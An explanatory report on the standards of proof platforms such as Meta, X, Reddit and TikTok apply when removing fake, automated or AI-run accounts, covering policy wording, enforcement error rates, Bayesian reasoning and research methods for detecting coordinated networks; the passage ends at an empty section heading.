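# How much proof platforms need before removing suspected AI-run accounts

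## Fake accounts, takedowns and standards of proof

Social media companies remove accounts they believe are fake, automated or part of a covert network. They almost never know for certain who is behind an account, so someone has to decide how sure they must be before removing it. Lawyers call that level of certainty the standard of proof. The question has become more pressing because AI models can now write and publish posts on their own, which lets one operator run many active accounts at little cost.

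Platforms remove accounts on two very different scales. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, the company acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. In the same six months Meta removed one covert network aimed at countries in the European Economic Area.

Such networks are usually small. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives sizes for twelve of them, and eight had fewer than 60 accounts, Pages and groups each. The smallest, run from Russia and aimed at Hungary before its election, had six Facebook accounts and four Pages. The largest, run from Israel, had 1,263 accounts and Pages. The twelve networks had 1,713 accounts in total, about as many fake accounts as Meta removed every twelve seconds in late 2025.

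### Two tracks

Nearly all enforcement is automatic. Software scores an account as violating and acts on it, often with no human review. Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, described how this worked when he was the company's vice-president of analytics. Before sign-up, the software blocked attempts that looked like mass creation, sometimes by shutting out whole ranges of internet addresses. At sign-up, it looked for combinations of signs such as suspicious email addresses and resemblance to accounts that Facebook had already removed. Most removals came within minutes of an account's creation. An account that showed no such signs got the benefit of the doubt until it started to behave badly or another user reported it. Facebook then disabled it if it had "a high probability of being fake", a threshold that Schultz did not quantify.

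The evidence here is thin and mostly technical: where the account was registered from, how fast it sent friend requests, and what it has in common with known fakes. Platforms don't have to establish who runs the account.

The totals also need careful reading. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that its quarterly count had swung from 1.4 billion at the end of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Schultz had already explained why such numbers vary so much. If a spammer tries to open a million accounts from one address and the software removes them at once, the total rises by a million although no user ever encountered them. Sign-ups that Meta blocks outright are not counted, according to the fake-accounts page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. TikTok's US business does publish the number it blocks. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement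 data*, reported more than 14 million fake accounts removed and nearly 65 million spam accounts prevented. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) attributes one rise in fake-account removals in 2023 to a new way of counting, which Meta adopted to match a longer window for appeals. A total like the one in PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026), which is a trade body's sum of Meta's data, therefore probably reflects the persistence of crude attackers more than the number of fakes that people encountered.

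In network takedowns, by contrast, staff investigators decide about a group of accounts. Meta's *Security* page describes a policy of removing each hostile network as a whole, since any accounts left behind can rebuild it. The investigators look for links such as accounts that run the same Pages, identical text that appears on several accounts within a very short time, and proxy servers that hide a location. They can also use information from outside the platform. Meta found one Russian network, built around an invented think tank called the International Burke Institute, after reviewing information from OpenAI.

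Takedowns can include genuine accounts. As Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, Gleicher wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that when fake accounts are central to a domestic campaign, the company removes everything directly involved, "inauthentic and authentic" alike. A person who posts under their own name can therefore lose their account if investigators show that they were involved in the operation.

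The two tracks inform each other. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes pairing "deep, expert investigations" with improvements in "scaled detection", meaning that staff work out how a new operation behaves and engineers then teach the software to catch it. Some cases don't fit neatly into either track. In 2026 Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had posted so little that ordinary behavioural software had almost nothing to score. Meta relied partly on the accounts' Hindi names, which a program had apparently generated. Some consisted of repeated consonants that no native speaker would use or could pronounce. Meta combined this evidence with oddities at registration and removed all the accounts under its fraud rules. It assessed that somebody was storing them for later sale or use, but said it could not rule out a single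 operator doing both.

### Automated, AI-run, inauthentic, coordinated

"Bot", "fake" and "troll network" mean different things, and each needs its own evidence, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

An automated account uses software to publish posts without a person triggering each one. For example, an account might post every reading above magnitude 4 from a public earthquake feed, under a label that says it is automated. It can use a fixed template instead of an AI model, and it breaks no rule on a platform that permits labelled automation.

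An AI-run account is one whose posts or replies an AI model produces and publishes with little or no human review. Such an account can be honest about its owner. For example, a shop might let a language model answer customers under the shop's own name and say so in the profile. Someone who reads a chatbot's draft before publishing it does not have an AI-run account, even if the model wrote every word.

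An inauthentic account misrepresents who is behind it, whether a person or a machine writes its content. One Iranian network that Meta removed in 2026 posed as activists, students and graphic designers living in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Those accounts would have been just as inauthentic if people had written everything. Meta's broader category of "fake account" also includes personal profiles set up for a business or a pet, even though these deceive nobody. Meta says it prioritizes accounts that seek to cause harm.

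Coordination involves several accounts acting together, and it need not be deceptive. Members of a trade union who all post the same appeal on the same morning, under their own names, are coordinating without deceiving anyone. Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) for networks that work together and use false identities to mislead people about who they are. Outside Meta the term is used more loosely. In *The Impact Assessment*, the research group EU DisinfoLab's guide for outside investigators, Grégoire (2021) complained that nobody had clearly defined it and that its meaning varied between platforms.

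One operation can be all of these at once. The Israeli network ran Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and political activists in several countries. It also ran clusters of fake accounts that used an AI company's model, through its API, to write comments tailored to each post, to make the main accounts look popular and reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta assessed the network as influence for hire, probably for several clients.

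AI use alone proves very little about whether an account should be removed. Meta found some use of generative AI in every covert network in that report, but in some cases only for a profile photograph. Plenty of ordinary users have AI-generated profile photographs too. Even with a perfect detector of machine-written text, a platform would still have to find out whether the account misrepresents its owner and whether it is acting with others.

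### Ways of being wrong

Because the evidence is uncertain, any rule for removing accounts will remove some genuine ones and miss some fakes. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are fake. Its software catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts. The software's rates are invented, but the share of fakes is based on Meta's estimate that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 4% in the third.

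| | Removed | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The 19 genuine accounts the platform removed are false positives, and the 10 fakes it missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of fakes caught, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of removed accounts that were fake, 40 out of 59, or about 68%. The base rate is the share of fakes in the whole group, here 5%.

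In this example, almost a third of the accounts the software removes are genuine, even though it wrongly flags only 2% of genuine users. This happens because genuine accounts outnumber fakes by nineteen to one, so 2% of them is still a large number compared with the fakes it catches. If only 1% of accounts were fake and the software's error rates stayed the same, it would remove about 8 fakes and 20 genuine users per 1,000 accounts, and precision (the share of removed accounts that are fake) would fall to about 29%.

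The right base rate depends on which accounts the platform is examining. A burst of registrations from one address may be nearly all fake, while accounts that have chatted with the same relatives for ten years almost never are. Meta's 5% is an average over active users, and if it still includes misclassified pet profiles, as the equivalent figure did in 2019, the share of harmful fakes is lower. Some genuine users are also more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Schultz's examples of genuine people who can look like spammers were teenagers who send masses of messages, enthusiastic new users in Brazil, and first-time internet users who are older or live in developing countries.

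Mistaken removals can look trivial as a share of all posts but serious as a share of enforcement actions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it had removed less than 0.1% of them wrongly. But Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), for the first half of that year, puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was therefore a mistake, and that rate matters more than the 0.1% to someone whose post was removed.

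Those figures cover enforcement in general. For fake accounts, Meta publishes the number it acted on, their estimated share of active users, and the "proactive rate", which was 99.9% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The proactive rate is the share of the accounts acted on that Meta found before any user reported them, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If software removed a genuine account by mistake and no user had reported it, the removal would raise the rate unless Meta later took it out of the count.

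### What a standard of proof is

The law requires stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Police in many countries need reasonable grounds to suspect someone before they search or arrest them. They must have facts to point to, not just a hunch, but the suspicion may well prove wrong. In a contract dispute, a civil court uses the balance of probabilities (Americans say "preponderance of the evidence"), which means the claim must be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to turn that into a percentage, though commentators tend to put it above 90%.

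The comparison is useful because platforms also have milder and harsher measures. Asking an account holder to confirm a phone number is a challenge that a genuine user can pass in a minute, so reasonable grounds might be enough for it. Permanently removing an account that holds fifteen years of photographs would probably call for stronger evidence. In 2019, Facebook gave doubtful newcomers time to show their intent, which let it wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic. The comparison is limited, however, because a court hears the accused before it convicts, whereas a platform commonly removes an account first and hears from its holder afterwards.

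A standard of proof also applies to a specific claim. "This profile is false", "one team runs these forty profiles" and "a government pays the team" are separate claims, and a company can be nearly certain of the first while guessing at the last. Meta removed the Israeli network's accounts but wrote only that the operation was "likely" working for clients.

Platforms seldom publish their standard of proof. Their rules describe forbidden conduct but usually leave out how strong the evidence of it must be. Gleicher wrote that Facebook acted on lesser kinds of inauthentic behavior, such as spam and fake engagement, only under specific, internally approved protocols. Outsiders have to infer the standard from the wording of the rules, leaked documents, data on errors and the companies' accounts of their takedowns.

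Error data, leaked thresholds and takedown reports can each mislead. Error data give an average, which can hide weak cases. If 900 of 1,000 removed accounts were each 95% likely to be fake and the other 100 only 55% likely, precision would be 91%, even though the platform had removed 100 accounts on evidence barely above the balance of probabilities. Leaked thresholds may be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Takedown reports describe the cases a company chose to make public, presumably among its best.

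## What a platform has to show

Platforms publish the rules for removing accounts, but they seldom publish how sure they must be that an account broke one. Each rule depends on a few facts, and if one of them is false, the removal has no basis in that rule. Some facts are much easier to establish than others. In 2021, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared the written rules of thirteen platforms and counted 154 policies, which dealt with users' behavior more often than with anything else. Its researchers suggested that this is because a platform can see what an account does and what it posts, but the owner may hide who they are, and the posts' effect on readers is hard to determine.

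### Meta's rules

Suppose thirty Facebook profiles pose as nurses in Ohio, and a team in another country writes all their posts. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the section of its Community Standards on deceptive networks, the company has to establish that the profiles are inauthentic because the nurses don't exist, that the same person or people control them, and that the team uses them to deceive Meta or its users about the identity or origin of the people they claim to represent.

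Instead of that deception, Meta can show that the team uses the profiles to evade enforcement or to silence someone with abusive reports. Meta also bans the "claimed use" of inauthentic accounts, so a firm that boasts to clients about its stock of fake profiles can break the rule even if Meta never finds them.

To call the network coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), Meta must establish two more facts. First, false identities must be central to the operation. They are here, because the operation would not exist without the invented nurses, but they would not be if a real hospital had padded its Page with a few fake followers. Second, the operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic, such as proxy servers that make traffic from an office abroad appear to come from a house in Ohio.

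For foreign interference, a platform must also show that the operators are in a different country from the audience they target. Meta lists both categories among the rules that require "additional information and/or context to enforce", which presumably means that investigators rather than front-line reviewers decide these cases.

Under these requirements, Meta doesn't have to show that the posts were untrue, that anyone paid for them, or that an AI model wrote them, and the policy doesn't mention AI.

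### What Meta has dropped

Meta publishes earlier versions of the policy in a change log. The current version is much shorter than the previous one, and the deletions don't all have the same effect.

| What Meta deleted | What it had to show under the old wording | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deception about the popularity of content or accounts | A network inflated likes, shares or audiences | Narrower rule: inflated numbers alone no longer count |
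| Deception about purpose | A network hid what it was for | Narrower rule: a hidden aim alone no longer counts |
| Deception about ownership or control | A network hid who owned or ran a Page or account | Narrower rule: hidden ownership counts only if it misleads people about identity or origin |
| CIB operators must "primarily seek to manipulate public debate" | The operators' main aim was political or social influence | Lower burden: a network that exists to make money can qualify |
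| Government Interference as a separate category | A government actor was behind the network | Lower burden: Meta has no category left that depends on proving this |

The narrowing is probably smaller than it looks. Fake followers mislead people about the "origin of an audience", which is still in the text, and Meta can remove fake accounts whether or not they belong to a network. Someone who hides the owner of a Page usually invents another owner, which is deception about identity. Meta also deleted a list of named techniques, such as using a connected network to spread content, and a catch-all for "substantially similar" deceptions, which leaves its staff less discretion.

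Dropping the requirement about public debate matters more, because motive is hard to prove. In the October 2020 *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher separated CIB from ordinary inauthentic behavior largely by motive. He described CIB as typically an attempt to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, while ordinary inauthentic behavior mostly boosted the reach of content, often for money. He also noted that investigators could easily confuse the two. Spammers were using American political topics to lure people to ad-filled websites, and their networks looked at first like political operations. Influence for hire is also hard to classify by motive, since the client wants to change opinions and the contractor wants a fee. Under the current wording, Meta can call a network CIB without determining what its operators wanted.

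The original rule did not include this requirement, however. In the earliest versions in the log, CIB meant several accounts or Pages working together to mislead people, with fake accounts at the centre. A later revision also required adversarial methods, a variety of techniques serving "overarching strategic objectives", and the aim of manipulating public debate. Meta has since removed the last two conditions. CIB is therefore easier to establish now than under the middle version, but on paper still harder than under the original.

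The rule on interference has changed even more. Meta originally had to show that a network acted on behalf of a foreign or government actor, which meant proving a relationship between the operators and that actor. It then split the rule into foreign interference, which depended on where the operators were, and government interference, which depended on whether Meta could attribute the network to a state. Now only the location test is left. Location is easier to establish than who directs the operators, but the test gives odd results in some cases. A domestic public relations firm that secretly works for a foreign ministry met the original definition but doesn't meet the current one. Exiles who use false identities to campaign in their home country can now count as foreign interference, even if they work for nobody.

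A government that runs fake accounts against its own citizens is engaged in coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), and Meta can remove the network without reaching a conclusion about the government. Meta decides separately what to say publicly about who is responsible.

### X's rules

X's *Authenticity* (2025) covers fake accounts, spam, impersonation and scams in a single policy. It gives the company several grounds for action, most of which require proof of fewer facts than Meta's do.

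For unauthorised automation, X has to show that software runs the account and that the account doesn't comply with X's developer policy. X doesn't have to show deception or a second account.

For a fake persona, X has to show that someone made up the identity and used it for disruptive or deceptive behavior. X lists AI-generated profile photos as a possible element, but only when the purpose is to deceive. It explicitly permits pseudonymous accounts, so an invented name with an AI-generated photo is not enough.

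To act against multiple accounts, X has to show that one operator runs them and that they post much the same content or promote one another. X lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes, such as separate accounts for different sports teams, so common control alone is not enough. Meta would also have to show that the accounts are inauthentic, while X can act even if the names on them are all genuine.

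X requires much less proof once it has already suspended someone. It reserves the right to suspend any other account that it believes the same holder "may be operating" in violation of the earlier suspension, regardless of when the account was created. Read literally, this standard is lower than the balance of probabilities, since X could believe that someone may run an account while thinking they probably don't. It is closer to the reasonable suspicion that justifies a police search. If the first suspension was a mistake, it can also lead X to wrongly suspend every account it links to the same holder.

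The same policy is more cautious about manipulated images and video. If X can't "reliably determine" that an item is misleading, it may take no action. As written, then, the policy requires better evidence for acting on a doctored video than for suspending a linked account. X may well be more careful in practice than the policy requires, and it can also use milder measures, such as locking an account until the holder gives a phone number or solves a puzzle. Someone with too many accounts may get to choose one to keep.

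### "If a human is not tapping on the screen"

In February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a crackdown on automation with a much blunter test. Social Media Today reported his warning that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting.

Taken literally, the test contradicts X's own rules. X's *Automation rules*, which the company updated that April, allow anyone to run an account that posts automatically to inform or entertain, as long as it follows the other rules. One of X's examples is a group of accounts that post when the Hubble Space Telescope passes over different cities, and nobody taps a screen to make those posts. X's *Developer Guidelines* require such accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in the profile, link to an account that a human manages,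 and use only X's official API, the interface other software uses to connect to the platform. X's *About automated account labels* describes a labelled account as "not human-run".

X then went further in August, when it launched bot accounts that can take bookings and answer questions about orders. *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the example of a coffee shop whose bot takes orders by message. These accounts have a handle and a display name but no password or login, according to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*. Software operates them with a secret key, so a human couldn't operate one by tapping the screen.

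The rest of Bier's announcement suggests a narrower meaning. He wrote that X wanted to support legitimate AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) but needed time to do it properly, and that people who urgently needed automation could use the official API. X already threatened permanent suspension for automation that avoids the API, such as a script that clicks through the website. The announcement therefore makes most sense as a warning that X would look harder for that violation. On this reading, X has to show how the posts reached the platform, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them.

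Users still had reason to worry, because Bier didn't define "associated accounts". The clause on earlier suspensions at least requires both accounts to have the same holder, but an "associated" account could be one that only shares a phone, an office or a household with the suspended one.

X has since removed the need for proof of some violations by blocking certain replies before they are published, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether they were spam. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, from late February, software using the API could reply to a post only if the post's author had mentioned or quoted the replying account.

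Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reported that X now asks holders of accounts that already look automated to prove a person is present, using a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID. Passing shows that a person was there at that moment but not who writes the posts, so someone who leaves an account to a language model all day can still pass in a few seconds. Failing is also ambiguous, because a genuine user may be away or may refuse to film their face.

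### When AI use is itself the violation

Of the major platforms, X comes closest to treating AI use as an offence. It allows AI-powered reply bots only with its prior written approval, so an unapproved AI reply is a violation even if it is helpful. X's public statements can be broader than this rule. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports that Bier explained the removals by describing X's core value as "an authentic pulse on humanity" and contrasting it with using AI to engage with people programmatically.

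Even on X, though, proof of AI use rarely decides the case. An automated reply to a stranger who never asked for one breaks the rules whether a language model or a fixed template produced it. Proof of AI is decisive only when a bot replies to people who invited it, sends one reply each time and lets them opt out, because X generally permits such replies but requires approval if AI generates them. Brands that run automatic reply campaigns need approval either way. X also expects some accounts to act by themselves. Its updated terms, effective October 9, 2026, clarify that users are responsible for features that "perform autonomous actions" on their behalf.

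Reddit cares mainly about whether a person is behind an account. TechCrunch reported in March 2026, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, that Reddit's policies allow people to use AI to write posts or comments, although moderators can set stricter rules for their own communities. If an account looks automated, Reddit may ask for proof that a human is behind it. The methods it was considering, described in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, are meant to confirm that a person exists without identifying them. Bots that Reddit permits carry an "[App]" label, which means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person", according to its chief executive, Steve Huffman, quoted in Social Media Today. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answers all day can therefore be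 within Reddit's sitewide rules, but an undeclared bot may break them even if it posts its owner's own words.

TikTok looks at scale and intent. In *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, Pegum (2024), a senior executive at the company, wrote that it bans the use of automation to register or operate accounts in bulk. It also bans fake personas, but only with "a demonstrated intent to mislead others", which sounds like a heavier burden than X's. Roberts, writing for a marketing trade site, quoted a 2025 rule against automation tools and scripts "designed to bypass our systems". None of these rules depends on AI. TikTok does require labels when AI realistically depicts people or scenes, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms, but that rule covers the content, not how the account is run.

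To classify accounts as a covert influence network, TikTok has to show that they coordinate, that they mislead its systems or users, and that they are trying to manipulate public debate. Meta dropped the last requirement, so a sophisticated network of false identities that exists only to earn money could count as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) on Facebook. TikTok would still remove such a network, but under its rules on spam or fake engagement.

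According to a 2021 summary by Carnegie researchers, YouTube's policy on spam and deceptive practices covered excessive repeated posting, scams, manipulated media, abusive live streaming and voter suppression. A person could do all of these without AI tools.

Running an account with AI is thus seldom a violation in itself. The invented nurses in Ohio would break Meta's rule even if interns typed every word, so Meta doesn't need to prove AI use to act against them. Nor is proof of AI use enough, since a labelled account that uses a model to summarise council meetings breaks none of the rules on automated posting. Traces of AI can still help to establish a fact that does count. For example, the same faulty output on several accounts may suggest that one operator controls them.

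### How far "coordinated" and "inauthentic" stretch

Critics argue that the key words in these rules are broad enough to fit almost any organised campaign. The standard example is from 2020, when Twitter and Facebook removed accounts associated with Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the American conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. The Washington Post had reported that the accounts belonged to a coordinated effort led by the group. Real people had posted scripted messages, mostly as comments and replies to news posts. The messages tended to cast doubt on the electoral process and play down the threat of Covid-19. WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* objected that supporters of many causes had organised online before, and that platforms had responded differently each time and sometimes not at all.

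The case is also difficult under the current rules. Someone who posts a script from their own account, under their own name, is not using an inauthentic account, and the organisation that wrote the script doesn't control the account in the ordinary sense. Meta would have to argue that supplying the words amounts to control, and that the posts misled readers about their origin because they looked spontaneous. Both arguments are possible, but they would also apply to a trade union that gives its members a text to post. TikTok says that people may authentically campaign together for a cause, yet it counts "working together to spread the same narrative" as a sign of coordination, so the outcome depends on whether the campaign deceived anyone. X can more simply treat repeated near-identical posts as spam, without deciding whether the people behind them were authentic.

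The platforms reply that they judge behavior, not content. Gleicher made this argument a few weeks after the Turning Point removals. He wrote that Facebook acts on the deception because some of the content that deceptive networks share breaks no rule. He admitted there were gray areas and said Facebook could also respond with warnings or reduced distribution.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that platforms punish opinions, since the same rule would apply to an identical campaign in favour of vaccines. It doesn't answer the complaint about inconsistency, because that dispute is over which behavior counts as "coordinated" and "inauthentic". Gleicher also defined CIB partly by its aim of manipulating public debate, which an investigator can hardly judge without reading the posts. Meta's current wording fits his argument better than its wording at the time did.

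The Carnegie researchers also pointed out that broad standards are harder to evade through loopholes and let a platform react to new tactics, while precise rules are more predictable for users. They noted that Facebook had been able to cite a specific policy for 94% of its major takedowns. That is some evidence that Facebook wasn't simply improvising, although citing a rule doesn't prove that the facts satisfied it.

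AI could make the disputed cases more common. A network of invented people is easy to classify because the identities are false. A campaign is harder to classify if real supporters let an AI model post through their accounts. X allows an app to act through someone's account if the person has expressly agreed, knows what the app will do and can stop it at any time. The supporters would all have consented, but one organiser would be writing all the posts.

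## The evidence and how it adds up

Rules like these depend on facts that a platform can't observe directly, such as who controls an account and whether the person in the profile exists. Software and investigators have to infer them from traces. Almost every trace can have an innocent explanation, so its value as evidence depends on how much more common it is among violating accounts than among genuine ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio.

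### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration patterns, such as bursts of sign-ups or names that look generated | Someone created the accounts in bulk | The platform | A school signs up a whole year group in one afternoon |
| Shared devices and internet addresses | The same people use several accounts | The platform | Families and campuses share them, and mobile networks put many customers behind one address |
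| Timing of posts | Software publishes the posts, or one team works a shift | Anyone who can collect the posts | People react to the same event or schedule their posts |
| Shared links or text | One source supplies the content | Anyone who can collect the posts | Supporters copy a petition, or local papers run the same agency story |
| Profile images | The person shown doesn't exist, or the picture belongs to someone else | Anyone who can view the profile | The holder wants privacy, or likes AI portraits |
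| Text that looks machine-written | A model wrote or edited the posts | Anyone who can collect the posts | The holder uses AI to translate or correct their own words |
| Tips from outside | What happened elsewhere, such as payments or the use of an AI service | The informant, and whoever they tell | The informant is mistaken, or wants a rival removed |

Only the platform can see the best evidence of common control, such as registration data and devices. Outside researchers work mostly with what accounts publish, so they can show that accounts behave alike much more easily than that one person runs them. An AI company can see what an operator asked its model to write, but usually not how the posts fared on a social network. That is why information from OpenAI helped Meta find the International Burke Institute network.

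Each kind of evidence also helps prove only some of the facts needed to show a violation. A shared phone is good evidence that two accounts have the same owner, but that doesn't prove a violation on X, which lets one person run up to ten accounts. An invented portrait suggests a false identity but doesn't show who operates the account.

### What one signal is worth

The earlier example of 1,000 accounts showed that when fakes are rarer, a smaller share of the accounts a detector flags are fake. The drop is drastic for very rare violations. If 4% of 10,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts will flag 380 of the 400 fakes and 96 of the 9,600 genuine accounts. About 80% of the flagged accounts would then be fake.

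Suppose the platform uses the same detector to look for something much rarer, such as members of one kind of covert network, which make up 1 account in 10,000. Among a million accounts there are 100 of them, and the detector flags 95. It also flags 9,999 other accounts, so about 1% of the accounts it flags are members of such a network.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one step when probabilities are written as odds:

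odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The detector flags 95% of fake accounts and 1% of genuine ones, so its likelihood ratio is 95. When 4% of accounts are fake, a flag raises the odds that an account is fake from 1:24 to about 4:1. For the rare type, which makes up 1 in 10,000 accounts, a flag raises the odds only from 1:9,999 to about 1:105.

A platform can therefore get better results from the same detector by running it only on groups where violations are common. The platform has to decide separately how high the final probability should be before it acts, and that decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

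### Adding signals together

Three moderately good signals can provide stronger evidence than one excellent signal. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the violation again occurs in 1 account in 10,000. The first signal raises the probability to about 0.2%, the second to about 4% and the third to about 44%.

This calculation works only if the signals are independent, meaning that a genuine account that sets off one alarm is no more likely than other genuine accounts to set off the next, and the same is true of violating accounts. If the second and third signals only repeat the first, the probability stays near 0.2%. For example, the school in the table had 300 pupils sign up in one afternoon, which produced a burst of registrations, a shared internet address and similar email addresses. One enrolment session explains all three, so an investigator who counted them as separate findings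 would greatly overestimate the chance of fraud.

Researchers can test whether two detectors err independently by checking how often they make the same mistake. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors of machine-written text on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when capable language models were not yet available. The detectors had 5,278 false positives in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between these two detectors is therefore much stronger evidence than either result alone.

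Other tools tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. Presumably the detectors reacted to the same features of non-native writing, so agreement among all seven was little more evidence than a result from one. Schnell cautions that the error rates may not apply to current detectors.

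### How researchers find coordinated groups

Researchers usually start looking for coordination by connecting accounts that share the same things. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) listed the posts each account had retweeted and the hashtags and links it had used, then gave every pair of accounts a similarity score between 0 and 1. Rare items count for more than popular ones, because each item has a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by ten has a weight of about 6.9, and a link shared by half has a weight of about 1.1.

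Silva and colleagues then compared each score with chance by simulating accounts that picked items at random, while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity the same. They drew 100,000 random similarity scores for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is the share of these draws at least as high as the real score, so a small p-value means chance rarely produces so much overlap.

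This comparison can change whether a pair of accounts looks suspicious. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so its overlap was suspicious. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, because accounts that post that much normally overlap even more. Two accounts with 500 hashtag uses each would typically have a similarity above 0.9 by chance alone.

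Researchers then discard connections weaker than a chosen cut-off, and published cut-offs vary a good deal. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, a study of the 2024 US election, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) required at least ten different links per account before they compared link sharing. For text, they compared posts within a one-day window and kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95. They labelled accounts coordinated if they were in the top 0.5% for connections to other well-connected accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also used a one-day window but set its text cut-off at 0.7, with a stricter second filter to limit false positives. In *Disinformation Impact and Platform Algorithm Assessments*, Rogers, Koronska and colleagues (2025) used a 24-hour window to find clusters of X accounts that shared TikTok links.

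The two text cut-offs are not directly comparable because similarity scores depend on the model that computes them. Still, there is no agreed standard. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of the field, describes the common thresholds as arbitrary and criticizes them for reducing a matter of degree to a yes or no. A rule that labels the top 0.5% as coordinated will label somebody in any network, even if nobody is coordinating.

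Comparing many accounts can produce false matches even when a platform uses p-values. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a cut-off of 0.01 could flag nearly 5,000 pairs as suspicious if nobody is coordinating.

Finally, researchers examine the clusters formed by the surviving connections. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) tested five kinds of shared behavior: retweets, hashtags, links, wording and images. Only retweets and wording still connected any pairs of accounts after the weaker connections were removed, and the researchers then checked each cluster by hand.

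### How often these methods are right

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that a platform had already identified, mixed with ordinary accounts that had posted on related topics. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34 on an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing.

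These results apply only to accounts active enough to score. About half of the known operation accounts passed the activity filters, compared with under 4% of the ordinary ones, so roughly half of the accounts in the final test belonged to an operation. On a real platform that proportion would be far smaller, so a much larger share of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined 26 operations and found tightly connected clusters almost everywhere, whether or not the cluster was the operation. When they combined seven kinds of behavior and picked out the strongest group, a median of 4% to 22% of its members belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. They concluded that a dense cluster "is not evidence of coordination". Single behaviors worked better. Their best result was a median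 F1 of 0.62 for reposts (F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1), but they had told the method how many accounts to look for.

Small groups are much harder to find than large ones. Iannucci and colleagues gave each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. The score averages zero among independent accounts. A fast search can reliably detect a fairly small group of k accounts among n once the average score within the group exceeds √n/(k − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1, or a typical p-value of about 0.14. A group of 11 needs a score of 10, or a p-value of about 1 in 60,000. Most of the networks in Meta's 2026 report had fewer than 60 accounts, so mildly unusual behavior would probably not have been enough to detect them.

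In theory, several kinds of shared behavior lower this requirement, and four equally strong, independent kinds would halve it. The actual gain was smaller, mainly because the average pair of accounts had only about 1.3 kinds of behavior in common.

Both studies also rely on operations that a platform had already caught. Iannucci and colleagues found that the crudest definitions of chance, which ignore ordinary daily rhythms, recovered the known operations best. They suggest this may reflect how the platform detects operations, since the accounts it caught were not hiding among normal posting patterns. Operations that did hide may be missing from the data, so the error rates for them are unknown.

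### Fans, activists and newsrooms

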